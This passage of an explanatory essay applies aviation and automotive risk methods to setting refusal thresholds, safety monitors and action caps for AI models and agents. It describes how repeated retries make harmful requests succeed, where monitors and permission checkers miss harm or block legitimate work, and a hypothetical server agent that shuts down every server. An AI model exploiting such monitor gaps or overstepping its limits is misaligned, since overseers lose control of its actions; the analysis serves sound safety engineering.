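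For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the successive cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 word fragments. About a third of the final group passed 20,000, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000, from 3,700 prompts. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%, from 1,900 prompts.

These estimates are not rates for real users, because RareTrap assembles its prompts from random numbers with the help of a second, smaller model. Changing that helper changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as controlled comparisons between models. The server engineers would still recognize the method's graded measure, which covers both ordinary and extreme events. The engineers could use the same staged search to find tasks in the replica that take unusually many servers offline.

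Researchers are quickly developing ways to estimate rare failures with less computation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts effort towards half-finished replies that seem likely to turn harmful, so it doesn't require building an unsafe model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches a model's internal activations instead, partly because text is hard to vary in small steps. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also studies what the rare replies have in common, but its experiments tested the readability of stories by a very small model. Any of these methods could supply more accurate values of *p* for the line through the top ten scores, but none would show the developer which kinds of prompt are missing from the test.

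### Choosing a refusal threshold

A forecast lets a developer compare refusal thresholds before release, including thresholds that no test prompt has reached. In the invented example with log S = −2t − 9, if the model could refuse every prompt whose risk exceeds a chosen level, the line would give both the number of refusals and the remaining harm.

| Refuse prompts with a risk above | Prompts refused per million | Harmful replies per million prompts |
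|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 0 | 250 |
| 10% | 650 | 80 |
| 1% | 2,600 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 5,900 | 2 |

A threshold of 10% prevents about two-thirds of the harm, and the model refuses fewer than one prompt in 1,000. At 0.1%, the model refuses nine times as many prompts, and only about 4% of them would have led to a harmful reply. These averages need less extrapolation than a forecast of the worst prompt in a million, because less than a quarter of the harm comes from the riskiest 1 in 10,000 prompts.

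Sampling thousands of replies to every incoming prompt to find its risk is impractical, so a separate monitor usually assigns a quick score and the developer sets a threshold on that score. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes how to choose the threshold from labelled examples so that a chosen error rate stays below a set level. The guarantee can hold either on average or with high probability. A high-probability guarantee requires a more cautious threshold and usually more examples. *C-SafeGen* (2026) similarly calculates an upper bound on unsafe output for a given filter setting and identifies the settings that meet a target. But it uses the same filter to define what is unsafe, so the bound doesn't cover harm that the filter can't detect.

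The guarantee for monitors depends on future inputs resembling the labelled ones, and it gives little assurance about failures too rare to appear among them. Testing for those failures directly takes many tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a needless delay. That regulator would need 915 tests without a failure to guard against a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

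Near misses can help the developer choose the monitor's threshold. The developer can rerun the test prompts with the monitor on, redefine *p* as the probability that a harmful reply gets past it, and fit a new line for each candidate threshold. Each threshold needs a new line because the monitor removes some of the highest scores and may leave an unusual mix of prompts that it handles badly. Since a forecast can be too low by a factor of 10 or 100, the developer should also check whether an error of that size would change the choice of threshold.

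Even an accurate forecast for single replies can understate the danger from a user who keeps trying. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a few attempts at each request to estimate the success rate after many. With the values in one of its simulations, 9% of harmful requests would succeed on the first attempt and 89% within 1,000 attempts. A threshold on each prompt therefore works better alongside a limit on how often one user can retry a refused request.

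After release, the developer can keep scoring a sample of real prompts and refit the line. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest risk seen so far to measure how close the model is to a failure, and using the line to forecast how much longer it can stay in use at low risk. In the invented case, the developer should expect about one prompt in 17,000 to have a risk above 50%. If one turns up far sooner, it may be of a kind the test set lacked, and the developer should look for others like it before trusting the forecast again.

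## Setting the limit from a target accident rate

To choose a limit, somebody has to forecast the harm under each possible limit and decide how often the harm may happen. They can then pick the loosest limit that keeps the estimated rate below that maximum. Air traffic planners worked this way when they considered whether aircraft cruising at high altitude could fly 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000. The required separation was the limit, contact between aircraft was the harm boundary, and the evidence was a large set of measurements of how far aircraft stray from their assigned heights.

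### Why 2,000 feet became 1,000

The *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (Doc 9574, 2012), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives the history of vertical separation between aircraft. Altimeters calculate height from air pressure, which they sense less accurately at higher altitudes. In 1960 the required vertical separation above about 29,000 feet therefore rose from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. The 29,000-foot threshold was based more on how high aircraft of the time could fly than on measured errors.

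The wider spacing left fewer flight levels at the altitudes where jets burn least fuel, and the fuel shortages of the 1970s made that expensive. Several attempts to narrow the spacing had already failed, mainly because nobody had a clear way to assess the risk.

One difficulty was deciding what to count. *Mathematical Approaches to Evaluating Aircraft Vertical Separation Standards* (Gilsinn and Shier, 1976), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses collisions per flying hour because a long flight is exposed to the danger for longer than a short one. It excludes near misses because pilots' reports of them are unreliable. Radar measurements of height avoid that problem.

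Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and four European countries studied the question from 1982. *Temporary Guidance Leaflet No. 6*, from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), describes how these countries used precise radar to measure the true height of aircraft in level flight. They compared this with the true height of the assigned level, which varies with air pressure. The difference combines the altimeter's error with any gap between its reading and the assigned level.

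In 1988 an ICAO panel concluded from these studies that a separation of 1,000 feet was technically feasible. The North Atlantic region adopted it first, on March 27, 1997, and the rest of the world followed.

### From a target to a height error

The panel first needed a target accident rate. Countries had proposed values between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. Most had projected historical accident rates to about the year 2000, allowed for some improvement in safety, and given vertical errors a share of the total. Another approach was to work out how many years would pass between collisions and adjust the rate until the interval seemed acceptable.

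The panel settled on 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per flight hour for technical errors, meaning errors in the equipment that measures and holds height. ICAO counts a collision between two aircraft as two accidents, so this allows one collision in 800 million flight hours.

From there the panel worked backwards, using a model that comes close to

accident rate = passings per flight hour × probability of vertical overlap

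A passing is when two aircraft assigned to neighboring levels cross, one directly above the other. The panel assumed that an aircraft would meet 2.5 oncoming aircraft per hour on its route. Because aircraft drift sideways, only 5.8% of those meetings would put one directly above the other, which gives 2.5 × 0.058 = 0.145 passings per hour. Dividing 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ by 0.145 gives about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, the highest acceptable probability that two aircraft assigned to levels 1,000 feet apart are actually at the same height.

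The passing rate was deliberately high, to leave room for more traffic. On a combined scale where the maximum is 2.5, European airspace scored only 0.575 in the panel's data. Better navigation, however, makes a collision more likely, because aircraft that follow the same line more exactly are more often directly above one another when a height error occurs. If the typical sideways error were half the assumed 550 meters, the risk would double. The manual therefore tells authorities to keep checking how accurately aircraft follow their routes.

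Even the overlap probability is too small to observe directly, so ICAO turned it into limits on the errors of individual aircraft. The JAA leaflet quotes the same limits. The last two columns below, calculated for comparison, give the shares that two standard curves would predict if both matched the allowed share beyond 300 feet.

| Height error | Allowed share of errors, less than | Gaussian curve | Laplace curve |
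|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond 300 feet | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Beyond 500 feet | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Beyond 650 feet | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

Another rule covers errors between 950 and 1,050 feet, which would put an aircraft at its neighbor's level. The share of errors in this range must be below 1.7 × 10⁻⁸.

Regulators then wrote equipment standards to keep errors within these shares. For aircraft of the same design in normal cruising conditions, for example, the average altimeter error may not exceed 80 feet, and the average plus three standard deviations may not exceed 200 feet. The planners chose the spacing first, then calculated the accuracy it required and made aircraft meet it. In Europe, controllers still keep military and other state aircraft that lack approval 2,000 feet from other aircraft, and controllers can return to the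 wider spacing in severe turbulence.

### How the assumed tail changes the answer

The Gaussian is the bell curve, whose tail thins out faster and faster. The tail of a Laplace curve shrinks by the same proportion with every extra foot, like the exponential curve that describes the server log when the shape is zero. In the table, the two curves agree at 300 feet but differ by a factor of about 66,000 at 650 feet. A planner who knew only the share of errors beyond 300 feet could not choose between them. With detailed data on smaller errors, the planner could tell the two curves apart, but would still not know whether the better-fitting one stayed accurate out to 1,000 feet.

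At 1,000 feet the gap is wider still. Campos and Marques (2002), in *On the Calculation of Collision Probabilities as an Assurance of Safe Separation*, considered two aircraft that fly permanently alongside each other, 1,000 feet apart in height, each with a typical error of 90 feet. The probability that they coincide is 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ per nautical mile with a Gaussian curve and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a Laplace curve, about 16 million times higher. (The two calculations differ slightly in method, but that accounts for very little of the gap.)

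With the Gaussian, a typical error of 90 feet would meet a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour even at Concorde's speed, while with the Laplace, an error of 50 feet would be too large even for an ordinary airliner. These figures greatly overstate the actual risk, because real aircraft spend little time directly above one another, but they show how much a safety case can depend on the choice of curve.

The evidence favors the slower tails. The central limit theorem, which is often the reason people assume a Gaussian, is a poor guide to rare, large errors. *On Probabilistic Risk of Aircraft Collision along Air Corridors* (Campos and Marques, 2021) compares curves in which the density of an error *z* is proportional to exp(−a|z|ᵏ), where *a* sets the spread. The curve is Gaussian when *k* is 2 and Laplace when *k* is 1. Large height deviations in European radar data fit a *k* of about 0.5, so their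 tail thins out even more slowly than the Laplace.

Moek and Smeltink (2005), in *Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean*, found a similar pattern when they combined the altimeter errors of dozens of aircraft types. The combined distribution looked roughly Gaussian in the middle and Laplace in the far tails. The curves they used for most types already had a Laplace component, which weakens this evidence. But a mixed fleet should also produce tails that fall off slowly, because a few badly calibrated aircraft can produce most of the large errors. For this reason, ICAO recommends trying to measure every aircraft and following up on those with unusually large errors.

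### Why operational errors needed their own target

A pilot who mishears an instruction may level off exactly 1,000 feet too high, even with a working altimeter. The original risk model excluded such cases, along with emergency descents, turbulence and maneuvers in response to collision alerts, because it covered only aircraft to which controllers had correctly applied the separation. A curve fitted to small altimeter errors cannot be used to estimate how often people misunderstand each other.

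At first, ICAO told regional authorities only to keep these risks from increasing. Planners in the North Atlantic also set an overall target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for loss of vertical separation from any cause. If technical errors reached their limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, the same amount would be left for all other causes.

Even brief operational errors can use up that amount. To account for aircraft flying level at the wrong height, North Atlantic analysts multiply the share of flying time spent at wrong levels by the probability that two aircraft at the same nominal level overlap. If that probability is one half, two minutes at a wrong level in every million flight hours would contribute as much risk as all the technical errors the target allows.

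The data for this calculation are much poorer than the radar measurements. Incident reports rarely state how long an aircraft stayed at the wrong level, so analysts use cautious estimates instead. European analysts treat controllers' mistakes separately, estimating how often controllers lose vertical separation and how often they fail to correct the mistake in time. Multiplying the frequency of these mistakes by an average passing rate would understate the danger, because they typically put an aircraft in the path of another one nearby.

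The second target made a practical difference in Africa. In 2005, a year before the planned change to 1,000 feet there, Moek and Smeltink estimated that the region would meet the technical target but miss the overall one. Planners who looked only at height-keeping would have concluded that the airspace was ready. Moek and Smeltink thought operational incidents were probably under-reported, so the true risk may have been higher. Limited traffic data also affected the technical estimate. They called for significant measures to reduce incidents and for better reporting.

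### Choosing a cap for the server agent

The same procedure can set the server agent's cap. The company agrees on a target, divides it among causes, estimates the outage rate at each candidate cap, and chooses a cap that meets the target even on a pessimistic estimate.

Suppose the agent performs a million tasks a year and the company will accept one outage in five years. That is 0.2 outages per million tasks. The company allots half of this, 0.1 per million, to outages caused by ordinary tasks that run into the cap and keep going. It reserves the other half for all other causes, including hardware faults and misread instructions.

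A task can exceed the cap because the cap blocks new shutdowns but can't recall those already under way. Assume that the share of servers offline overshoots the cap by an exponentially distributed amount, averaging 2 percentage points. An outage at 40% then requires an overshoot of 40 − *c* points, where *c* is the cap, and

outages per million tasks = tasks stopped per million × e^(−(40 − c)/2)

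With a cap of 20% and a tail shape of 0, the curve fitted to the log implies that 713 tasks per million would reach the cap. Each of those tasks has a chance of e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, of overshooting by 20 points, which gives 0.032 outages per million tasks.

| Cap | Tasks stopped per million, shape 0 | Outages per million, shape 0 | Outages per million, shape 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3,778 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
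| 20% | 713 | 0.032 | 0.051 |
| 25% | 135 | 0.075 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 25 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| No cap | 0 | 0.9 | 19.5 |

For a target accident rate of 0.1, the cap can be 25% under the central estimate (shape 0) but only 20% under the pessimistic estimate (shape 0.1, the upper end of the 95% interval). The company should choose 20%, because the pessimistic curve is consistent with the log, and under that curve a 25% cap would lead to almost twice the agreed rate.

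A cap of 22% would also meet the target, with a pessimistic estimate of 0.085. But if the 400 large peaks in the log came from only 100 separate causes, the interval for the shape would extend to 0.2. The pessimistic estimate would then be 0.13 at a cap of 22% and 0.07 at a cap of 20%, so only the 20% cap would meet the target.

A tighter cap also makes the estimate depend less on the assumed shape of the tail. Without a cap, the engineers have to extend the curve to 40%, and the results for shapes of 0 and 0.1 differ by a factor of more than 20. With a 20% cap, they need the curve only up to 20%, a level that some tasks in the log passed, and the two results differ by a factor of 1.6. The cap will interrupt about 700 to 1,100 tasks per million, most of them needlessly, and the company still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

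### The overshoot matters as much as the cap

Capping the agent replaces one uncertain tail estimate with another, because the engineers now need to know how often a stopped task overshoots by 20 points, ten times the average overshoot.

If the average overshoot were 3 points instead of 2, a 20% cap would allow 0.9 outages per million on the central estimate, the same as no cap. Larger overshoots would then become rarer at the same rate as higher peaks in the log, by a factor of about 2.7 every 3 points, so a stopped task would be as likely to reach 40% as one left running. A cap reduces the risk only if overshoots become rarer with size faster than peaks do without a cap.

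The log was recorded without enforcing the cap, so it contains no overshoots, and the engineers have to measure them by enforcing the cap in the replica. They can also set a standard for the equipment, as the aviation regulators did. If overshoots are exponentially distributed with an average of 2 points, about 8% of stopped tasks should overshoot by more than 5 points and about 0.7% by more than 10. If the measured shares are higher, the calculation is too optimistic. The engineers could then lower the cap, or make the agent shut servers down in smaller batches so that fewer shutdowns are under way when the cap takes effect.

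Smaller overshoots would not prevent the agent's equivalent of flying at the wrong level, which is the earlier example of misreading a list and shutting down every server. That error would cause ten outages per million tasks, 50 times the company's entire target. If the agent sends all the shutdown commands before the software detects that any server is offline, no cap on the measured share will stop it. The software would instead have to count the servers that the agent has ordered offline and refuse the command that would take the total past 20%.

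The company can't confirm its target by waiting for outages. By the rule of three, it would need 30 million tasks without an outage, or 30 years of work, to show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per million. Aviation authorities have the same problem, so they monitor height errors and passing rates instead. This monitoring still relies partly on fitted curves, because showing directly that the proportion of height errors over 650 feet is below 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ would take about 19 million independent measurements with none over 650 feet.

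### Who sets the target for an AI system

In aviation, governments agreed on the technical target through ICAO, and each region agrees on its own overall target, so the people who fit the curves do not decide how many accidents are acceptable. A regional planning group is accountable for the result. It reviews the system every year using data from a separate monitoring agency, and if the estimated risk exceeds the target, it has to look for ways to reduce it.

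The server company could divide the work in the same way. Whoever is responsible for outages should set the target, and the engineers should calculate which caps meet it. The outage rate when people did the maintenance is a natural starting point, as historical accident rates were for most of the aviation studies. The company has good reason to choose the target carefully because it suffers much of the harm from an outage, but its customers also lose service and may want a say in the target through their contracts.

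This arrangement is harder to defend when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. A developer that decides how often its model may give usable instructions for a dangerous chemical accepts a risk on behalf of people who have not agreed to it and may gain nothing from the model. An outside body would be the obvious choice to set that target, but AI has no established counterpart to ICAO's panel, with its agreed accident rate and method of checking it.

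Even if such a body existed, it would have trouble choosing a target rate. ICAO can count accidents without grading their severity because almost any collision between airliners at cruising height would kill everyone aboard. Harm from AI systems ranges from a brief outage to mass casualties, so one rate could not cover all of it. The worst harms also have no historical rate to start from. US agencies now recommend severity scores for incidents and near misses, but these do not establish how often an event of a given severity is acceptable.

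The unit of the target also matters. Flight hours work well for aircraft that cruise at similar speeds, but AI tasks vary much more, and a target per task becomes looser in practice if developers give agents longer jobs. Even a tiny rate can permit a lot of harm when people use language models so much. With several billion prompts a day, one harmful answer per billion prompts would mean several harmful answers daily.

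A target also depends on whose accidents are added together. ICAO's target covers all the traffic in an airspace, across all airlines, but a target that a company sets for itself covers only its own copy of an agent. If 1,000 companies each ran the server agent for a million tasks a year and exactly met the overall target of 0.2, together they would have about 200 outages a year. If the copies shared a flaw, many of those outages could happen on the same day, and no single company's calculation would include that possibility.

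## Weighing needless interventions against protection

A target accident rate limits harm, but it doesn't account for the cost of the interruptions needed to meet it. The server agent's 20% cap meets the company's target but stops about 700 tasks per million, nearly all needlessly. Whether that is too many depends on how much an interruption costs compared with an outage. If the company can estimate that ratio, even roughly, it can calculate which cap minimizes the combined cost of interruptions and outages.

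### Finding the cheapest cap

For a cap of *c*, the expected cost per million tasks is

expected cost = H × outages(c) + I × needless stops(c)

where H is the cost of an outage and I the cost of a needless stop. Raising the cap allows more outages but causes fewer stops. The total is lowest where a slightly higher cap would add as much in outage costs as it saved in stops.

On the central estimate from the log, the number of tasks stopped per million is 20,000·e^(−(c − 10)/3), and the number of outages is that figure times e^(−(40 − c)/2). Only about one of the 713 tasks stopped by a 20% cap would have caused an outage, so we can treat every stop as needless. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives

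cheapest cap = 40 − 2 ln(K/2)

where K is H/I, the cost of an outage measured in needless stops.

| Cost of an outage, in needless stops | Cheapest cap | Tasks stopped per million | Outages per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.6% | 57 | 0.114 |
| 10,000 | 23.0% | 266 | 0.053 |
| 100,000 | 18.4% | 1,232 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8% | 5,720 | 0.011 |

Each tenfold increase in the ratio of outage harm to stop harm lowers the best cap by 4.6 points, so the company doesn't need a precise figure. If an outage is as bad as 10,000 stops but the company believes it is as bad as 30,000, it will choose a cap of 20.8%, and the combined harm from outages and stops will be about 16% higher than necessary. The tail's shape parameter also has little effect, since raising it from 0 to 0.1 lowers the best cap only from 23% to about 21.5%.

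The formula also shows how much an outage would have to cost to justify an existing cap. A 20% cap is cheapest if an outage costs about 44,000 times as much as a stop. If each stop wastes $50 of an engineer's time, the company is acting as if an outage costs $2.2 million. Managers who think the real figure is far lower should reconsider the cap.

The company still needs the target as an upper limit, because its own costs don't include all of the harm to customers. In the first row of the table, the cheapest cap allows 0.114 outages per million, slightly more than the agreed 0.1.

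### The option to wait

The rule is simpler for a one-off decision, such as whether to let an agent delete a database. Here *p* is the probability of harm, *H* is how bad the harm would be, and *I* is how bad a needless block would be. If blocking the action would reliably prevent the harm, the developer should block it when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*I*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *I*/(*H* + *I*). If the harm is 10,000 times as bad as a needless block, this threshold is about 1 in 10,000.

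This rule would be far too strict for the server agent. A task that has reached 12.4% has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going on to 40%, so the rule would stop about 9,000 tasks per million instead of 266. It doesn't account for the option of stopping the task later, at 15% or 20%, by which time most tasks will have finished or turned back. However, waiting leaves less room for an overshoot.

### How engineers tuned ACAS X

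Aircraft collision alerts involve the same choice between acting now and waiting. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the intended successor to TCAS, the system that tells pilots to climb or descend. TCAS follows hand-written rules that are hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the latest TCAS update had taken nearly six years, despite containing only a few changes.

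For ACAS X, designers instead assign penalties to unwanted events and use a computer to work out when to alert. A near collision carries a large penalty, and giving, strengthening or reversing an alert carries a smaller one. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each combination of heights, vertical speeds and time remaining, it calculates the expected penalty of every available alert and of giving none. In flight, the system looks up the option with the lowest expected penalty. If another aircraft is at nearly the same height but still some way off, the best option may be to wait until it is clear which aircraft will pass above the other.

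The main safety measure is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Katz and colleagues report an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be actual collisions. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 3.6% means that for every 1,000 near mid-air collisions without the system, 36 occur with it, including any it causes.

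Holland and colleagues estimated the risk ratio from millions of simulated encounters, generated with a statistical model fitted to nine months of US radar data. To measure needless alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy areas around airports, once with each system. The recordings came from a program that monitors TCAS alerts, so the replays probably could not reveal alerts that ACAS X would give where TCAS gave none.

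The team produced nine versions in fifteen months, adjusting the penalties after each round of tests. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS, but more of the disruptive kind that order a climb or descent. The engineers raised the general penalty for an alert and added one that grew with the change in vertical speed the alert required. The first version also reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The engineers therefore raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite.

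The final version of ACAS X had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS, and gave 28% fewer disruptive alerts. The paper reports a 59% reduction in all alerts in its abstract and summary table, but 50% in its main text. The 59% figure fits the breakdown by type of operator, in which alerts fell by 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets. The overall reduction must lie between 52% and 64%, which rules out 50%. ACAS X did worse than TCAS on one measure, strengthening its alerts 6% more often because it starts with the gentlest alert that should work.

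The ACAS X engineers adjusted the penalties for events such as collisions and reversals until the system behaved acceptably, and required it to do at least as well as TCAS on their measures. They didn't have to decide what fraction of a collision a reversal was worth. The server engineers could similarly show managers the stops and outages expected at each cap, which may be easier to judge than a ratio of penalties.

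ACAS X reduced both collisions and alerts, which changing the TCAS thresholds alone would probably not have done. It accounts for uncertainty about where the aircraft are and what they will do next. For example, when two aircraft in level flight approach head-on, 500 feet apart vertically, TCAS always alerts but ACAS X does not. Engineers should therefore check whether a better measure of danger would reduce both accidents and needless interventions before they argue over a threshold.

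### Tuning to a biased estimate

Repeated tuning has its own risk. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a simulation study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, found that the usual method often underestimates the probability of a near collision. That method simulates an encounter with perfect altimeters and accounts for altimeter error only when calculating how far apart the aircraft passed. The study included the errors from the start, so they could change which alerts the pilots received.

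In encounters with turns or changes in vertical speed, the usual method's estimates were 5% to 7% too low for TCAS and 9% to 39% too low for a development version of ACAS X. Small sensor errors can have large effects by triggering a different alert. In one encounter where only one crew followed TCAS's instructions, the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically with one set of sensor errors and 53 feet apart with another.

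The study suggests a possible explanation for ACAS X's larger bias, which is that engineers tuned the system using the biased estimates. The study's artificial encounters do not represent the traffic in any real airspace. But the same risk applies whenever engineers choose a limit by trying many candidates, because the estimate probably exaggerates the result of the candidate that scores best. The server engineers should keep part of the log out of the tuning and use it once, to test the final cap. They should also test the cap in the replica with delayed or slightly wrong counts of offline servers.

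The same study cites a 2022 European validation in which ACAS X issued about 60% fewer alerts than TCAS and had a safety benefit of 16% to 24% when pilots followed the alerts. The reduction in alerts matches the 2013 result, but the safety benefit is much smaller than the earlier 59%. The two evaluations used different encounters and versions.

### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars, derives its limits from physics instead of accident or near-miss rates. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They distrust near misses as evidence because a count of how often a safety driver had to take over depends on how easy the test roads were, and because they think the link between near accidents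 and accidents probably does not hold in rare, difficult cases.

Their best-known rule gives the gap a car needs so that it can stop in time if the car ahead brakes hard:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

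Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, and the rear car takes half a second to respond while accelerating at 0.3 g. If it can then brake at 0.6 g, it travels 72.4 metres before stopping. The front car, braking at no more than 1 g, travels at least 31.9 metres, so the gap must be about 40 metres. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated the gap for many other braking assumptions at the same speed. If the rear car might manage only 0.05 g, as on ice, and the front car might brake harder than 1 g, the gap rises to 727 metres.

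The guarantee therefore holds only if the braking assumptions are correct, and assumptions that cover every case would make driving impractical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if B is infinite, a car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent normal traffic. They want regulators to settle on reasonable values, so regulators would still have to weigh protection against needless caution.

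Using different limits in different conditions can ease the conflict. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and calculating a worst case for each. The main uncertainty is then whether the car has recognized its category correctly. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to classify the road surface and visibility from a camera image every two seconds, and adjusted the limits to match. The controller completed every simulated trial and did better than a conventional one. However, the simulation contained only conditions the model had labels for, such as dry, wet or snowy roads.

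Researchers have also used recorded driving to make RSS less cautious. Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021), in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, developed a way to fit its parameters to ordinary and dangerous driving without needing much collision data. Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tested a modified formula that replaces the assumed maximum acceleration with the car's own acceleration a moment earlier and adds a minimum gap for stationary cars. They tested it on 6,146 car-following episodes from Shanghai, 223 of them near-crashes.

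Across the episodes, the modified formula allowed higher speeds and shorter gaps than the original. In most of the near-crashes, it raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 seconds with human drivers to 4.08 seconds with one type of automated control. It is sensible to use a log's routine events to measure needless caution and its near misses to measure protection. But a formula that works in 223 recorded near-crashes could still fail if a car ahead braked harder than any in the recordings. Yang and colleagues, reviewing other calibration studies, warn that parameters matching average human driving may be too lax for bad conditions and too strict for good ones.

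### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses labelled examples of failure to set a threshold that limits the share of future failures missed. Unlike the outage estimates, it requires no assumption about the shape of the tail.

Suppose a monitor reads the server agent's plan before each task and gives it a risk score from 0 to 100. The engineers have 19 bad plans, meaning plans that took more than 30% of the servers offline in the replica. They want the monitor to miss no more than 10% of such plans.

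The method ranks the scores of *n* bad examples from highest to lowest and sets the threshold at the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable miss rate. With 19 examples and a miss rate of 10%, that position is 0.9 × 20, or 18. If the three lowest scores are 41, 38 and 22, the 18th is 38, so the monitor should block every plan that scores 38 or more.

This works because a new bad plan from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the other 19. The monitor misses it only if it takes one of the last two places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

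The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 19 examples that the engineers might have collected. For the set they have, there is about an 8% chance that the true miss rate is above 20%. With 19 examples, the lowest miss rate they can guarantee is 5%, and guaranteeing one in 1,000 would take at least 999 examples of failures. Few developers will have that many real accidents, so they have to use near misses or failures provoked in tests, and the guarantee then covers only those.

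Conformal calibration places no limit on needless blocks, so the engineers have to count them separately. Suppose 600 of 20,000 harmless plans score at least 38, and 1,800 score at least 22. Lowering the threshold from 38 to 22 would reduce the guaranteed maximum miss rate to 5%, but would block 1,200 more harmless plans. If one plan in 1,000 is bad, the lower threshold would catch about one more bad plan in every 20,000 plans. The change is worthwhile only if missing that plan would do more harm than 1,200 needless blocks.

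As with language-model monitors, the guarantee fails if future bad plans stop resembling the labelled ones, for example after an update to the agent. The plans that the engineers provoked with difficult jobs may never have resembled those in ordinary service. A threshold set from fixed examples will not adjust when the plans change, but online versions of the method update it as new results arrive.

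### AnySafe

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) used conformal calibration to control how close a robot may come to a situation its user wants to avoid. The user supplies an image of the unwanted outcome, such as objects in the wrong part of a table. A learned model scores how similar the robot's current view is to that image, and calibration sets the score that counts as a failure. A filter then predicts whether the robot could still avoid failure after its next action, and takes control if not.

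In a simulation, the researchers defined failure as a car coming within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres of a forbidden position, and calibrated a threshold for each. The car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively, so calibration controlled the distance.

Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the 0.5-metre version of their filter for a miss rate of 0.5%, but it classed 8.2% of unsafe states as safe. (They list these errors as false positives, and their precision figures make sense only if "positive" means safe.) The calibration guarantee covers the similarity score, whereas the filter acts on a learned prediction of what will happen next. They assumed that errors in this prediction would be small.

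They also recorded 30 runs in which a real robot arm swept objects across a table towards a forbidden region, then replayed the runs with the filter on. The objects came closer than the threshold distance in less than 2% of the recorded states. Lowering α from 10% to 1% made the filter intervene earlier and keep the objects farther away. The method has been shown to work only for images like those in the model's training data, and it needs many labelled examples.

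### Approving an AI agent's actions

Developers now use automatic checkers to approve or block the actions of AI agents. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) defines a checker's miss rate as the share of unauthorized actions it approves, and its false-block rate as the share of authorized actions it blocks.

Published false-block rates vary widely and often come from small or easy tests. In *Parallax* (2026), a checker blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration and 18 of them, or 36%, in its strictest one. With only 50 actions tested, the true false-block rate in the default configuration could still be almost 6%. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a checker for robots made no false blocks in 1,000 simulated trials but let 17 unauthorized actions through. The simulation drew a clear line between permitted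 and forbidden actions, and the researchers expect false blocks in real use.

Many false blocks come from missing or unsuitable information, which a different threshold would not fix. Of the 18 false blocks in *Parallax*, 14 came from a classifier trained on malicious prompts rather than agent actions. In 15 of the 22 runs with false alarms in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the user had approved a recipient in ordinary text, but the checker used only a formal list.

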